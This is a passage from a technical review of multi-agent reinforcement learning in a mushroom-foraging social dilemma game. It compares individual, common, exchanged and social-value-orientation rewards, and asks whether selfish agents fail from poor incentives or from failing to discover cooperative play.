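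Players also no longer have a selfish reason to eat green. Green is worth 0.61 to its eater after one generation and 0.71 after two, and never more than 0.78, while red is worth 1.05 after one generation and at most 1.07. A volunteer could not keep the map alive by eating green, so the comparison with Chicken would also fail. Blue could still be worth up to 1.84 units to its eater, but only if other players ate its blue offspring.

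The game would also be very short under this reading. Suppose the map starts with 20 mushrooms of each colour, players eat every mushroom before it spoils, and *k* stays at 4. With digestion times of 0, 5 and 10, the five players would finish all the food in about 310 steps, less than a third of the shortest episode. Even with a much larger starting stock, the food would eventually run out.

### Testing the effect of freezing

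No published experiment appears to vary only the freezing time in the mushroom game. Comparing results from Melting Pot and SocialJax would not isolate the effect of freezing time, because the two versions also differ in other ways. Willis and colleagues suggest that future work study how systematic changes to an environment, such as making resources scarcer, alter the incentive to cooperate. The closest precedent is by Leibo and colleagues, who varied the abundance of resources and other features of their games and tracked how the learned behaviour changed.

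The experiment looks feasible, since Google DeepMind publishes editable code for the game. One useful version would change only how long blue mushrooms take to digest, keeping rewards and regrowth fixed. With red mushrooms about 4 steps apart, eating a blue mushroom adds more to immediate welfare than eating red if digestion takes less than 8 steps, and less if it takes more. Agents trained on the group's total reward should therefore eat more blue when digestion takes 5 steps than when it takes 15. Agents trained only on their own reward should change much less, because a blue mushroom gives its eater no reward. Varying the digestion time of green mushrooms would be a better test for these agents, because freezing could determine whether regrowth makes helping worthwhile there.

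## What agents learn under individual, common and blended rewards

Researchers can change an agent's incentives without changing the game's rules by training it on a different reward. Guo and colleagues did this in SocialJax's mushroom game. Five agents that each trained on their own reward together earned 232 units per episode, while agents that trained on the group's total earned 398. Agents that trained on a blend of the two earned the most, 415.

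### Keeping a share and giving away the rest

Reward exchange covers the ground between training on an agent's own reward (individual reward) and training on the group's total (common reward). Each of the *n* agents keeps a share *s* of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others, so it trains on

*s* × (own reward) + [(1 − *s*) / (*n* − 1)] × (sum of the others' rewards).

Exchange redistributes reward without creating any, so the agents' new rewards still add up to the group's total.

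The exchange ratio *r* is the weight on a co-player's unit of reward divided by the weight on the agent's own:

*r* = (1 − *s*) / [(*n* − 1) *s*].

For five players, the ratios that Guo and colleagues used correspond to these shares.

| Exchange ratio | Share kept | Share given to each other player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
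| 0.75 | 25% | 18.75% |
| 1 (common reward) | 20% | 20% |

An agent already gives away half of what it earns at a ratio of 0.25. At a ratio of 1, each agent receives a fifth of the group's total reward, so it does best by raising that total.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of their rewards agents in one-shot games must give away before helping the group is in each agent's own interest. Its measure, the self-interest level, is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while the choice that is best for the group is also best for each agent, whatever the others do. A level near 1 means that a little sharing is enough. The lowest possible level for *n* agents is 1/*n*, which amounts to common reward.

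In the earlier one-choice example, a player who takes 1 unit keeps *s* of it after exchange, while a player who gives the others 3 units gets back 3(1 − *s*)/4. Helping earns the player more when *s* is below 3/7, so the self-interest level is about 43%. At that level, each player keeps three sevenths of its reward and gives one seventh to each of the others.

The level falls as the group grows, even if the mushrooms' total rewards stay the same. With *n* players it is 3/(*n* + 2), or 25% for ten players and about 3% for a hundred. The exchange ratio stays at 1/3, but each agent has more co-players to share with. Willis and colleagues likewise found that cooperation in some one-shot games with large groups requires agents to share almost all their rewards, though in others the difficulty doesn't grow with the number of players.

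An older measure, the selfishness level, is the smallest fraction of the group's total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make some outcome that is best for the group a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its choice alone. The self-interest level is more demanding, because helping must be better even when others don't help. In the one-choice example, the two measures give equivalent results. Each helper raises the total by 2 and loses 1, so the selfishness level is 1/2, which is equivalent to an exchange ratio of 1/3.

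Nobody can calculate the level directly in a video game, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They started with selfish agents, then lowered the share of its own reward that each agent kept, step by step, to find the largest share at which the group did about as well as at its best. Starting with selfish agents makes the test harder because exchange has to change habits the group has already learned. With seven players, they put the level between 0.29 and 0.33 in the Commons Harvest orchard (an exchange ratio of roughly 0.33 to 0.4) and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up (roughly 0.4 to 0.5). In the mushroom game, exchange did not improve results for their agents, which had first trained in groups of increasing size.

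### The ratio at which red stops paying best

The same reasoning gives a threshold for each colour. We count a unit of the eater's own reward as 1 and a unit of anyone else's as *r*, and ignore freezing and regrowth for now. A red mushroom is worth 1 to its eater. A green one is worth 0.4 plus 0.4*r* for each of four other players, or 0.4 + 1.6*r*. A blue one is worth 3*r*.

| Exchange ratio | Red | Green | Blue |
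|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Blue beats red when *r* is above 1/3, and green beats red when *r* is above 0.375. Blue beats green when *r* is above about 0.29, so green is never the best of the three when all are equally close. An agent that responded only to these values would eat red at a ratio of 0.25 and blue at 0.5.

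### Measured returns

Guo and colleagues trained agents with PPO at each ratio and reported the average return per episode, with its standard deviation.

| Exchange ratio | Return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 232 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 342 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 415 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 410 | 11 |
| 1 (common reward) | 398 | 1 |

The returns are almost certainly totals for the five players. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, as in the paper's Clean Up settings, a player who ate blue mushrooms without ever having to walk would add only 150 units to welfare.

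The simple thresholds correctly predict that the return levels off from 0.5. But they predict no improvement at 0.25, where the group made 60% of its total gain. The standard deviation at 0.25 is about six times the next largest. Some training runs may have moved away from red while others did not, but the published averages are not enough to confirm this.

Accounting for the time agents spend frozen while digesting makes the mismatch worse. With SocialJax's digestion times, and assuming the next mushroom is always 4 steps away, an agent gets more reward per step from blue mushrooms than from red only above a ratio of 0.57, and from green only above 0.60. By this calculation, agents should still have preferred red at 0.5.

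Regrowth has the opposite effect, because an agent that receives part of everyone's reward also benefits more from the mushrooms that others eat later. The next table includes freezing and one generation of regrowth. It assumes that players eat every new mushroom, that each player is equally likely to get it, and that each colour has only one chance to regrow, which is the less generous reading of the rules.

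| Exchange ratio | Red, value to the eater per 100 steps | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 13.4 |
| 0.75 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 16.1 | 24.4 |

Red is clearly best at 0, tied with blue at 0.25, and well behind at 0.5. That fits the measurements much better, including the wide spread at 0.25, where a small difference between runs could lead agents to favor either red or blue. The exact tie is partly luck, because green and blue would both be ahead of red at 0.25 if eating released three spores for red and three for green, as in one description of the Melting Pot game.

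To find the least exchange that resolves the dilemma, Guo and colleagues picked the smallest ratio whose return is at least 95% of the best. Here the cutoff is a return of about 394, and the smallest ratio that meets it is 0.5. Common reward also meets it, so by this standard it did about as well as the blend. Guo and colleagues leave a formal estimate of the self-interest level to future work, but their results suggest that agents can keep between a third and a half of their rewards. The 43% from the one-choice example falls in that range, but the range is too wide for this to be a strong test.

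### Why more blue does not mean more welfare

Guo and colleagues also counted the blue mushrooms that agents ate, as a measure of willingness to sacrifice for the group. They tested two more methods, both of which use information about the whole group during training. MAPPO is a version of PPO in which the part of the network that predicts future reward receives all the agents' observations. VDN (value decomposition networks) learns a value for each agent's action, and these values add up to a prediction of the team's reward. The row for SVO (social value orientation) refers to agents with an altruistic target, explained below.

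| Training method | Blue mushrooms eaten | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 4.1 | 232 |
| VDN | 10.0 | shown only as a curve |
| SVO at 90° | 12.3 | 401 |
| Reward exchange at the best ratio | 15.6 | 415 |
| Common reward | 19.6 | 398 |
| MAPPO | 23.0 | shown only as a curve |

Agents with a common reward ate four more blue mushrooms than agents with the best exchange ratio but earned 17 fewer units of reward. Social value orientation (SVO) agents ate the fewest blue mushrooms of the three groups and earned slightly more than agents with a common reward.

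These counts are probably totals for the group as well. In SocialJax's Coins game, where a coin of an agent's own colour is worth 1 unit, the count of such coins under common reward (164.07) matches the return (164). If the mushroom counts are also group totals, the 20 blue mushrooms under common reward gave about 59 units, or 15% of the return, and red and green mushrooms gave the rest.

Going from 4 blue mushrooms to 20 adds about 46 units, but the return rises by 166, so most of the improvement over individual reward must come from somewhere else. Green mushrooms are the likely source, because each one gives the group 2 units and helps to keep the supply going. A count of green mushrooms would settle this, but Guo and colleagues don't report one. If their blue counts were averages per player instead, blue would account for about three quarters of the return under common reward, and this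 explanation would fail.

Chasing blue mushrooms can also waste time. Suppose there is always a green mushroom 4 steps away. Eating it adds 2 units over 19 steps, so a blue mushroom adds more per step only if it is less than 8.5 steps away. Agents that cross the map for blue mushrooms will eat more of them but lower the total. In SocialJax, each orange mushroom eaten by mistake also lowers the group's total by 1 unit, so eating 17 more would be enough to explain the gap between common reward and the blend.

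VDN and common-reward PPO both learn from the team's reward, but one group of agents ate half as many blue mushrooms as the other. How much agents help depends a good deal on the learning method, even when the objective is the same.

### Credit assignment and lazy agents

A simple case shows how much noise common reward adds to an agent's learning signal. Suppose all five players eat only red, at random times that don't depend on one another. Each player's meals then add equally to the variation in the group's total, so an agent causes only a fifth of the variation in a common reward. With exchange, the agent's share of the variation is

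1 / (1 + 4*r*²).

An agent's share of its own learning signal is 80% at a ratio of 0.25, 50% at 0.5 and 31% at 0.75. At 0.5, the share is more than double what it is under common reward, and blue still earns more reward than red.

Under common reward, laziness is a failure of learning, because an agent that stops eating lowers its own reward along with everyone else's. The others' meals add so much noise to the shared reward that the agent may never detect the loss. Under individual reward, by contrast, an agent that leaves the blue mushrooms to others earns more reward by doing so.

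The harm from weak credit assignment is clearer in Clean Up than in the mushroom game. In Clean Up, Guo and colleagues measured a return of 0 under individual reward, 1,780 at a ratio of 0.5 and only 970 under common reward. The drop from 1,780 to 970 is large even given the standard deviation of 340 across the 0.5 runs. In the mushroom game, common reward fell only 4% short of the best blend, probably because the shared rewards arrive at the moment of eating, whereas an agent that cleans the river in Clean Up has to wait for apples to grow and for someone to pick them. Guo and colleagues rate the mushroom game as easy and Clean Up as very hard.

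In the main PPO runs, all the agents shared one network, which may also have made laziness less likely. One agent can't easily learn to stand idle if the same network also controls the four that are working. However, the training curves were nearly identical when each agent had its own network.

Willis and colleagues saw a related failure in Commons Harvest. Even with what was effectively a team reward, seven agents together collected fewer apples than one agent trained alone, so all seven would have been better off if six had stayed out of the way. The agents had no reason to compete, so the loss came from poor coordination. In Clean Up, after training with exchange, one agent cleaned full-time, never picked an apple, and got its reward from its share of the others' harvest. Its own harvest was the same as a lazy agent's, although it was working for the group rather than free-riding.

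### Social value orientation as a penalty

Social value orientation (SVO) is a term from psychology for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. Researchers write it as an angle, with 0° for someone who cares only about their own outcome, 45° for someone who gives both sides equal weight, and 90° for someone who cares only about others. Two formulas convert this angle into a reward for learning agents, and the same angle can lead to quite different behaviour under each.

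McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a penalty. They first calculate the angle of the rewards that the agents actually received:

reward angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

The agent then trains on

own reward − *w* × |target angle − reward angle|,

where the weight *w* sets how much a deviation from the target costs. Guo and colleagues adopted this formula. They chose the weight that worked best at 90° and kept it while they varied the angle.

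| Target angle | Return in Mushrooms |
|---|---|
| 0° | 5.94 |
| 22.5° | 51.26 |
| 45° | 291.55 |
| 67.5° | 321.22 |
| 90° | 400.85 |

The return rises steadily with the angle, but it starts unexpectedly low. Agents at 0° are supposed to be self-interested, yet five of them together earned about 6 units, compared with 232 for agents trained on their own reward.

The penalty is probably the cause. At 0°, the formula does more than reward the agent for its own gains. It also deducts reward whenever the others gain something, unless the agent gains far more. The next table shows the results for single meals, with angles in radians and a weight of 0.5, the value in the published Clean Up settings.

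| Event | Reward angle | Agent's reward with a 0° target | Agent's reward with a 90° target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent eats red | 0° | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Another player eats red | 90° | −0.79 | 0.00 |
| Anyone eats green | 45° | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The agent eats blue | 90° | −0.79 | 0.00 |
| Another player eats blue | 37° | 0.43 | 0.29 |

With a target of 0°, an agent gets almost no reward for eating a green mushroom and loses 0.79 for eating a blue one. It also loses 0.79 whenever another player eats a red one. An ordinary self-interested agent would gain 0.4 from eating a green mushroom, and its reward would not change when another player ate a red one.

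The table doesn't explain the whole collapse, because a red mushroom still gives its eater the full 1 unit. Orange mushrooms may be part of the answer. McKee and colleagues smooth the rewards, so the angle depends on each agent's recent rewards instead of those from a single step. If SocialJax does the same, an agent that is ahead of the others can reduce its penalty by lowering everyone's reward. Suppose its recent reward is 1 and the others average 0.25, which gives an angle of 14°. Eating an orange mushroom takes 0.2 from everybody and lowers the angle to about 4°. With a weight of 0.5, the smaller penalty would make up for the lost 0.2 in about three steps, if the angles stayed roughly the same. Guo and colleagues publish no count of orange mushrooms that could be used to test this.

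Results from other games support the view that 0° under this formula differs from individual reward. In Coop Mining, the return was 210 at 0° and 446 under individual reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma arena, the corresponding returns were 23 and 144. The weight may also matter. McKee and colleagues used smaller weights (0.2 in their apple-harvesting game and 0.1 in Cleanup), and their groups with a 0° target learned much as ordinary selfish agents had in earlier studies.

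Agents at the altruistic end are also not purely altruistic, because the formula still counts their own reward in full. In the table, an agent with a 90° target still gets more from eating red than from eating blue. Without smoothing, blue becomes the better choice only when the weight is above about 0.64. The measured return of 401 suggests that the penalty was stronger than in this example, either because the weight was larger or because smoothing made the effect of each meal last longer.

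The angle also doesn't depend on how large the rewards are, and with an ordinary arctangent it can be the same for gains and losses. In SocialJax, a green mushroom gives every player 0.4 and an orange one takes 0.2 from every player, yet both have an angle of 45°. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness over Equality* that an agent that gains while the others lose can likewise have the same negative angle as one that loses while the others gain. To rule out negative angles, they rescale each agent's smoothed reward using the lowest and highest values it has reached so far.

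### Social value orientation as a weighted sum

Madhushani and colleagues used a simpler formula, in which the agent trains on

own reward × cos θ + average reward of the others × sin θ.

The agent has no target that it could miss. At 0°, it trains on exactly its own reward, and at 90°, its own reward has no weight.

With five players, averaging the others' rewards divides each co-player's unit of reward by four, so the formula gives an exchange ratio of *r* = tan θ / 4. Blue beats red when θ is above about 53° (tan θ > 4/3), and green beats red when it is above about 56°.

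| Angle | Equivalent exchange ratio | Best colour when all are equally close |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | red |
| 45° | 0.25 | red |
| 53° | 0.33 | red and blue tie |
| 63° | 0.5 | blue |
| 72° | 0.75 | blue |
| 76° | 1 | blue |
| 90° | no weight on own reward | blue |

An agent at 45° weights the average of the others' rewards as heavily as its own reward, so it gives each co-player's reward only a quarter of the weight it gives its own. An angle of 45° is therefore far from common reward, which corresponds to 76°. Beyond 76°, the agent values a unit of reward for a co-player more than a unit for itself.

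With a target of 45°, the penalty formula encourages equal rewards, which a group can achieve whether everyone earns a little or a lot. The weighted sum encourages something different at 45°, so Guo and colleagues' return of 292 with the penalty formula is weak evidence of how agents would do under the weighted sum. Their reward-exchange result of 342, at a ratio of 0.25, is a closer guide.

In the Melting Pot version, Madhushani and colleagues trained agents with angles from −15° to 90° together. Those with low angles ate red mushrooms and even some orange ones, while those with high angles ate more green and blue. This agrees with the thresholds, but no agent had an angle between 0° and 60°, so the experiment can't show where the change occurs.

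### Altruism and equal shares

A high total reward can be divided very unevenly. When McKee and colleagues gave every agent a 90° target, the groups collected far more reward than those with lower targets. In Cleanup, the average return was 564, compared with about 1 at 45° and −10 at 0°. But a small part of the population received most of the reward, and equality was lower than in most other groups. The same could happen with mushrooms, since a player who specialises in blue ones rewards the others but not itself. The SocialJax results give only totals, so they don't show whether it did.

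Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tried to achieve both a high total reward and a fair division of it. Their agents train on a weighted combination of everyone's expected future rewards, in which an extra unit counts for more when it goes to an agent with less. The researchers tested this method in a two-player version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, with ten training runs per method.

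| Reward | Group reward per step | Equality of rewards (1 = equal) | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |

Selfish agents earned a reward of 0.12 per step. With the shared reward, one agent always cleaned while the other took nearly all the apples. The two methods led to similar amounts of cleaning, but agents that split the work earned about 60% more reward.

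The comparison changes two things at once. The combined reward favours equality, and it is also more altruistic than a shared reward because it gives the other agent a weight of 0.7 and the agent itself only 0.3. Wei and colleagues varied the two parts separately. More weight on the other agent increased cleaning, but equality fell sharply at the extreme. A stronger preference for fairness left the amount of cleaning about the same and divided it more evenly.

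Rewarding fairness can also backfire when agents differ. In an apple-harvesting game where half the agents earned three times as much per apple as the rest, Demir and colleagues found that agents with the penalty form of SVO mainly hit the high earners with their beams, which remove an agent for a while. Removing a high earner narrows the gap in rewards, which the formula counts as an improvement even though nobody has cooperated more. Penalising unequal rewards directly instead made the low earners stop moving altogether.

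All players in the mushroom game have the same abilities, but they can earn different amounts depending on which mushrooms they eat. A player who eats blue mushrooms rewards the others and falls behind them. A formula that compares raw rewards then penalises that player for the gap, and the player's quickest way to catch up is to eat red mushrooms.

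## Whether self-interested agents fail from bad incentives or from not discovering good ones

A self-interested agent may fail to help the group because helping more would lower its own reward, given how the others play. This failure of incentive calls for different rewards or rules, such as reward sharing, which makes helping worthwhile for an agent that would otherwise lose by it. An agent may also fail to help even though helping would raise its own reward, because its learning algorithm never finds the more helpful behavior. Better training may be enough to fix this failure of discovery, with every agent as selfish as before.

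The main evidence for a failure of discovery in the mushroom game comes from Willis and colleagues, who set out to measure the game's self-interest level and came to doubt that it was a social dilemma.

### Adding one player at a time

Their agents learned with PPO, and each had its own network with a small memory, so different agents could settle into different roles. The researchers used a curriculum, which means training on easier tasks before harder ones. Training began with a single player on the map. After 9,000 episodes (18 million steps), they added a second player and trained for another 9,000 episodes, and so on up to five players. Every agent trained only on its own reward, and the researchers repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

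They then introduced reward exchange and, in nine steps, lowered the share of its own reward that each agent kept. With five players, the share falls from 83% to 20%, at which point every agent trains on the group's total reward. One of the steps is 43%, the share at which helping breaks even in the one-choice example.

If selfishness had been holding the group back, welfare should have risen when agents shared more of their rewards, as it did in Commons Harvest and Clean Up. In the mushroom game, welfare fell slightly, which Willis and colleagues took as a sign that there was no dilemma to resolve. This result alone can't establish that, because sharing rewards also makes learning noisier, and agents with settled habits may not discover a better way of playing. The researchers therefore also measured a Schelling diagram.

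### A diagram with selfish agents on both curves

For cooperators, the researchers used agents from one seed of the curriculum, before any reward exchange. For defectors, they trained new agents with all five players present from the start. Both kinds were self-interested, so the labels describe only their behavior. The curriculum agents ate more green mushrooms, while the others ate almost only red ones. The researchers then mixed the two kinds in every proportion and averaged the rewards over 225 episodes.

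An agent generally earned more with a curriculum policy than with a defector's policy. Welfare was highest with four cooperators and one defector, so replacing the last defector with a cooperator lowered it. This violates the first condition in the researchers' definition of a social dilemma, that welfare rises whenever an agent switches to cooperation.

The welfare peak is weaker evidence here than the individual payoffs, because a game can fail the welfare condition and still contain a conflict between individual and group interests. In the earlier example with fixed diets, five green-eaters together earn about 71 units per 100 steps, while four green-eaters and one red-eater earn about 82, because green-eaters leave red mushrooms uneaten. Yet each player would rather be the one eating red. If agents earn more for themselves by eating green, however, the red-eaters are failing to serve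 their own interests.

Willis and colleagues say the red-eating groups converged to an equilibrium with low individual rewards. This equilibrium can't be a Nash equilibrium if each agent would gain by switching. It is a point where learning stops, which is a weaker property.

### Why it helps to start alone

A green mushroom gives each of *n* players a reward of 2/*n*, so a lone player gets 2, twice the reward from a red one. With two players, green and red give the eater the same immediate reward, and with five, green gives only 0.4. Willis and colleagues think the curriculum works because agents get used to eating green mushrooms while the immediate reward is high, and experience the regrowth that makes them worth eating later.

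Regrowth strengthens the effect because a lone player also eats everything that grows back. If we apply the three-spore rule, count one generation of offspring, and assume each of the *n* players is equally likely to eat each new mushroom, a red mushroom is worth 1 + 0.75/*n* to its eater and a green one is worth 5.15/*n*.

| Players | Green, at once | Red, after one generation | Green, after one generation |
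|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 5.15 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.19 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

Green is better with up to four players and slightly worse with five. An agent that starts in the five-player game has to look at least two generations ahead to see any advantage in green, while an agent that starts alone sees one immediately.

Freezing makes it harder for a lone player to learn to eat green mushrooms. If mushrooms are 4 steps apart and a green one takes 10 steps to digest, the player gets about 0.37 units per step from green after one generation and 0.44 from red. Counting a second generation puts green ahead, at 0.68 to 0.58. A lone player's map also empties only through its own eating. If it ate only red, the 80 mushrooms that grow from a starting stock of 20 would last about 320 steps at one every 4 steps, and it would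 earn nothing for the rest of a 2,000-step episode.

For agents that start as a group of five, trying green once is likely to go badly, because the others eat red and leave the new green mushrooms to spoil. An agent would have to keep eating green, including the new mushrooms that its earlier meals produced, before it benefited from the change. PPO adjusts a policy in small steps, so it can settle on red even if consistently eating green would give the agent more reward.

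Agapiou and colleagues deliberately built this kind of trap into another Melting Pot game. In some versions of Chemistry, agents can run reaction cycles that produce food, or they can pick up a distractor molecule that pays a low, constant reward for as long as they hold it. Agents easily learn to hold the distractor, and then often find it very hard to explore anything better. Exploration is easier when there are fewer distractors than players, because some agents have to go without one. Red mushrooms may act as a similar distractor. Agents could turn to green mushrooms once the red ones disappear, but the green ones may have spoiled by then.

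A result from Madhushani and colleagues also looks like a failure of discovery. They placed agents in four test situations with pretrained partners and scored each agent from 0 for the worst in that situation to 1 for the best. Agents that had trained on the test situation itself should have scored highest. They averaged 1.00 in the Prisoner's Dilemma but 0.90 in the mushroom game, so in at least one mushroom situation an agent that had trained elsewhere earned more. The gap could partly be noise between training runs, but it suggests that training directly on one's own reward doesn't reliably find the best selfish policy in this game.

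### How strong the evidence for discovery is

The curriculum agents differed from the defectors in more than their early experience of green. They had already trained for 36,000 episodes when they first played in groups of five, and for 45,000 by the end of that stage. Willis and colleagues don't report how long the defectors trained. If it was a single stage of 9,000 episodes, some of the cooperators' advantage may come from being better at finding food. The researchers also chose their learning settings by how well a lone player scored, which may favour agents that start alone. The cooperators came from only one of the five seeds, and the diagram has no significance test.

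The agents probably didn't keep eating green mushrooms just out of habit. In Commons Harvest, the same procedure produced agents that harvested with restraint in groups of up to four, but the restraint collapsed in larger groups. These learners could evidently drop a cooperative habit when it stopped benefiting them. In the mushroom game, they trained for 9,000 episodes as a selfish group of five and still ate more green mushrooms than the defectors did. They also ate red ones, so they could have shifted towards red gradually. That they didn't is probably the best evidence that green mushrooms were worth eating for their own sake.

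When bad incentives cause the failure, by contrast, agents tend to help less as they come to understand the game. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents in a river-cleaning game with hidden rules, played for five rounds in a row. In the first two rounds, the agents learned nearly all the rules they would ever learn, but with almost every model, fewer and fewer agents then did the cleaning. Cleaning takes time that an agent could spend picking apples, so knowing how to clean gave an agent no reason to do it itself.

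### Which kind of game it is

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about the mushroom game. Madhushani and colleagues compare it to Chicken. They expect a selfish player to eat green mushrooms when all the others eat red, and red when the others eat green or blue.

The diagram that Guo and colleagues measured for SocialJax suggests the opposite. Agents had an incentive to defect out of fear when some co-players defected, but they did better by cooperating when all the others cooperated, as in a Stag Hunt. However, an appendix to the same paper classifies the game as Chicken, also known as Snowdrift.

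The two labels conflict because an agent whose co-players all defect should cooperate in Chicken and defect under fear. The appendix describes Snowdrift more loosely, as a game where cooperation yields benefits even if the partner defects. A green mushroom fits that description because it gives its eater a reward of 0.4 whatever the others do. Strict Chicken also requires that cooperating beat defecting when nobody else cooperates.

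| Basis | Better choice when few others cooperate | Better choice when most others cooperate | Closest classic game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument by Madhushani and colleagues | cooperate | defect | Chicken |
| Diagram by Guo and colleagues | defect | cooperate | Stag Hunt |
| Diagram by Willis and colleagues | cooperate, in general | cooperate, in general | none, since cooperating usually pays |
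| One choice between red and blue | defect | defect | Prisoner's Dilemma |

Together, these accounts cover every possible combination of incentives at the two ends of the diagram. They would contradict each other if they all described the same choice in the same game, but they don't all describe the same choice or exactly the same game.

### Differences in the rules

Digestion times probably don't explain the disagreement. Red mushrooms freeze their eater in SocialJax but not in Melting Pot, which should have made selfish agents in SocialJax more willing to eat green. With mushrooms 4 steps apart, red gives its eater 3.4 times as much reward per step as green in SocialJax, compared with 5.6 or 8.8 times in Melting Pot, depending on which description is right. Slower eating does postpone the shortage of red, which gives a selfish agent less reason to eat green. But at SocialJax's pace, five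 players would still finish the 80 red mushrooms of the earlier example in 224 steps, compared with 64 in Melting Pot, and an episode lasts much longer than that.

The rule for orange mushrooms could explain part of it. In Melting Pot, eating an orange mushroom destroys red ones. A group that depends on red mushrooms then runs short sooner, which makes green ones more valuable there and fits Chicken. In SocialJax, eating an orange mushroom instead lowers every player's reward by 0.2. An agent trained on the group's total reward loses 1 unit for eating one, while an agent trained on its own reward loses only 0.2, so defectors have less reason to avoid them. Each one a defector eats lowers its own return by the same amount whoever its partners are, so careless defectors could make cooperation look better at every point on the diagram. This carelessness can't explain why defection gave a higher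 return when others defected.

Regrowth is a stronger candidate. A selfish agent can gain by maintaining the green supply if each mushroom releases three spores, but not if each colour has a single chance to regrow, which is the rule Guo and colleagues describe. If their program follows that rule, defecting among defectors is the correct selfish choice. But the rule would also favour defection among cooperators, and they found the opposite, so it can explain only the defectors' end of their diagram.

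### Differences in who counts as a cooperator

Demir and colleagues point out that games like these have no fixed actions for cooperating and defecting, so researchers have to label behaviour as one or the other. In their apple-harvesting game, for instance, picking the last remaining apples counts as defection. For the mushroom diagrams, Guo and colleagues sorted agents by the reward they trained on, and Willis and colleagues sorted them by whether they had gone through the curriculum, rather than directly by what the agents ate.

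The defectors in the two diagrams trained in much the same way, on their own rewards, in a full group and without a curriculum. Poor training of the defectors therefore can't explain why the diagrams differ, although it may distort both. The cooperators trained on different rewards. Those in SocialJax trained on the group's total reward and would give up their own reward for a larger gain to others. Those in the Melting Pot experiment trained on individual rewards and ate green because doing so increased their own reward.

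This difference could produce fear in one diagram and not in the other. An agent trained on the group's total reward eats blue mushrooms, which give it no reward of its own, even when its partners do nothing for it in return. In SocialJax, such agents each ate about three more blue mushrooms per episode than individually rewarded ones, if the published counts are group totals. Each blue mushroom takes 24 steps, including the walk, so eating three takes as long as eating about five red ones. A selfish agent's average return was 46 units, so the extra blue mushrooms alone could reduce a lone cooperator's return by about a tenth. A selfish agent that has learned to eat green mushrooms makes no such sacrifice. Both diagrams could then be accurate, with one showing that altruists do badly among defectors and the other that far-sighted selfish agents do well among them.

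The other end of the SocialJax diagram may be partly an artefact of training. Cooperators trained only with cooperators, and defectors only with defectors. A policy usually works best with the kind of partners it trained with, so each strategy looks better among players who share it, which is the Stag Hunt pattern. Guo and colleagues report this pattern for six of their nine games, including Coins. In Coins, taking the other player's coin gives the taker a reward of 1 whatever the other player does, so a competent defector should gain nothing by leaving it. If cooperators earn more than defectors when their partners cooperate, the defectors were probably playing badly with unfamiliar partners.

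The same bias affects the diagram by Willis and colleagues, but only at one end. Their cooperators generally earned more even among defectors, where familiarity favored the defectors, so that result is hard to dismiss. It also agrees with the Chicken account that a selfish agent should eat green when nobody else does. Among four cooperators, the bias favors cooperating, because nobody trained a defector specifically to exploit four green-eaters. Such an agent might well earn more than a fifth green-eater. If so, the game would be Chicken after all, with the added problem that agents starting in a full group don't discover that they should volunteer.

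The diets in the experiment by Madhushani and colleagues don't settle the matter. Their five selfish agents ate the colours in similar proportions, so the group did not split into volunteers and free-riders as a simple game of Chicken might suggest. But their selfish agents didn't split up in the two-player Chicken game either, where they all mixed cooperation and defection in much the same way. Each agent also did half of its training with copies of itself, which discourages separate roles.

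### Green and blue are different problems

The argument that agents fail to discover good incentives rests on green mushrooms. Eating one rewards the eater immediately and helps maintain a supply that also benefits the eater. Blue mushrooms give the eater no reward, and eating green ones brings most of the same benefits from regrowth, because both colours release the same red and green spores.

A selfish agent that eats blue instead of green gives up 0.4 units and stands still for 5 more steps, under every published set of digestion times. It produces an average of 0.6 new blue mushrooms, each worth 0.75 units to the agent if somebody else eats it. Even if others ate every one, the agent would get back 0.45 units in the next generation, hardly more than it gave up, and it could have used the extra 5 steps to reach another red mushroom 4 steps away. Later generations could add more, but only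 if other selfish players kept eating blue, and they have the same weak incentive. The one clear exception is a map with no green left, where eating blue could bring green back.

A curriculum doesn't change the incentives, because a lone player gets no immediate reward from blue, and in larger groups the reward always goes to someone else. Selfish agents that avoid blue are mostly responding correctly to those incentives.

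It is less clear whether this hurts the group. Before introducing reward exchange, Willis and colleagues suspected that their agents were eating too few blue mushrooms. Exchange should have corrected that, but welfare didn't rise. On a dense map, what agents lose while frozen could explain this. But the agents may also have failed to discover the value of blue mushrooms under the new rewards. The researchers don't report counts by colour, so it is not known whether exchange led any agents to eat more blue mushrooms.

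The improvement under reward exchange in SocialJax is ambiguous for a related reason. Sharing changes an agent's incentives, but it also makes the benefit of eating green mushrooms immediate. At an exchange ratio of 0.5, a green mushroom immediately gives its eater 1.2 units, compared with 1 for a red one, so the agent doesn't have to learn about regrowth. Sharing could thus fix a failure of discovery even if the incentives were already good. The higher returns under exchange, which probably came mainly from green mushrooms, therefore don't show that selfish agents had a good reason to avoid them.

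### An experiment that could decide

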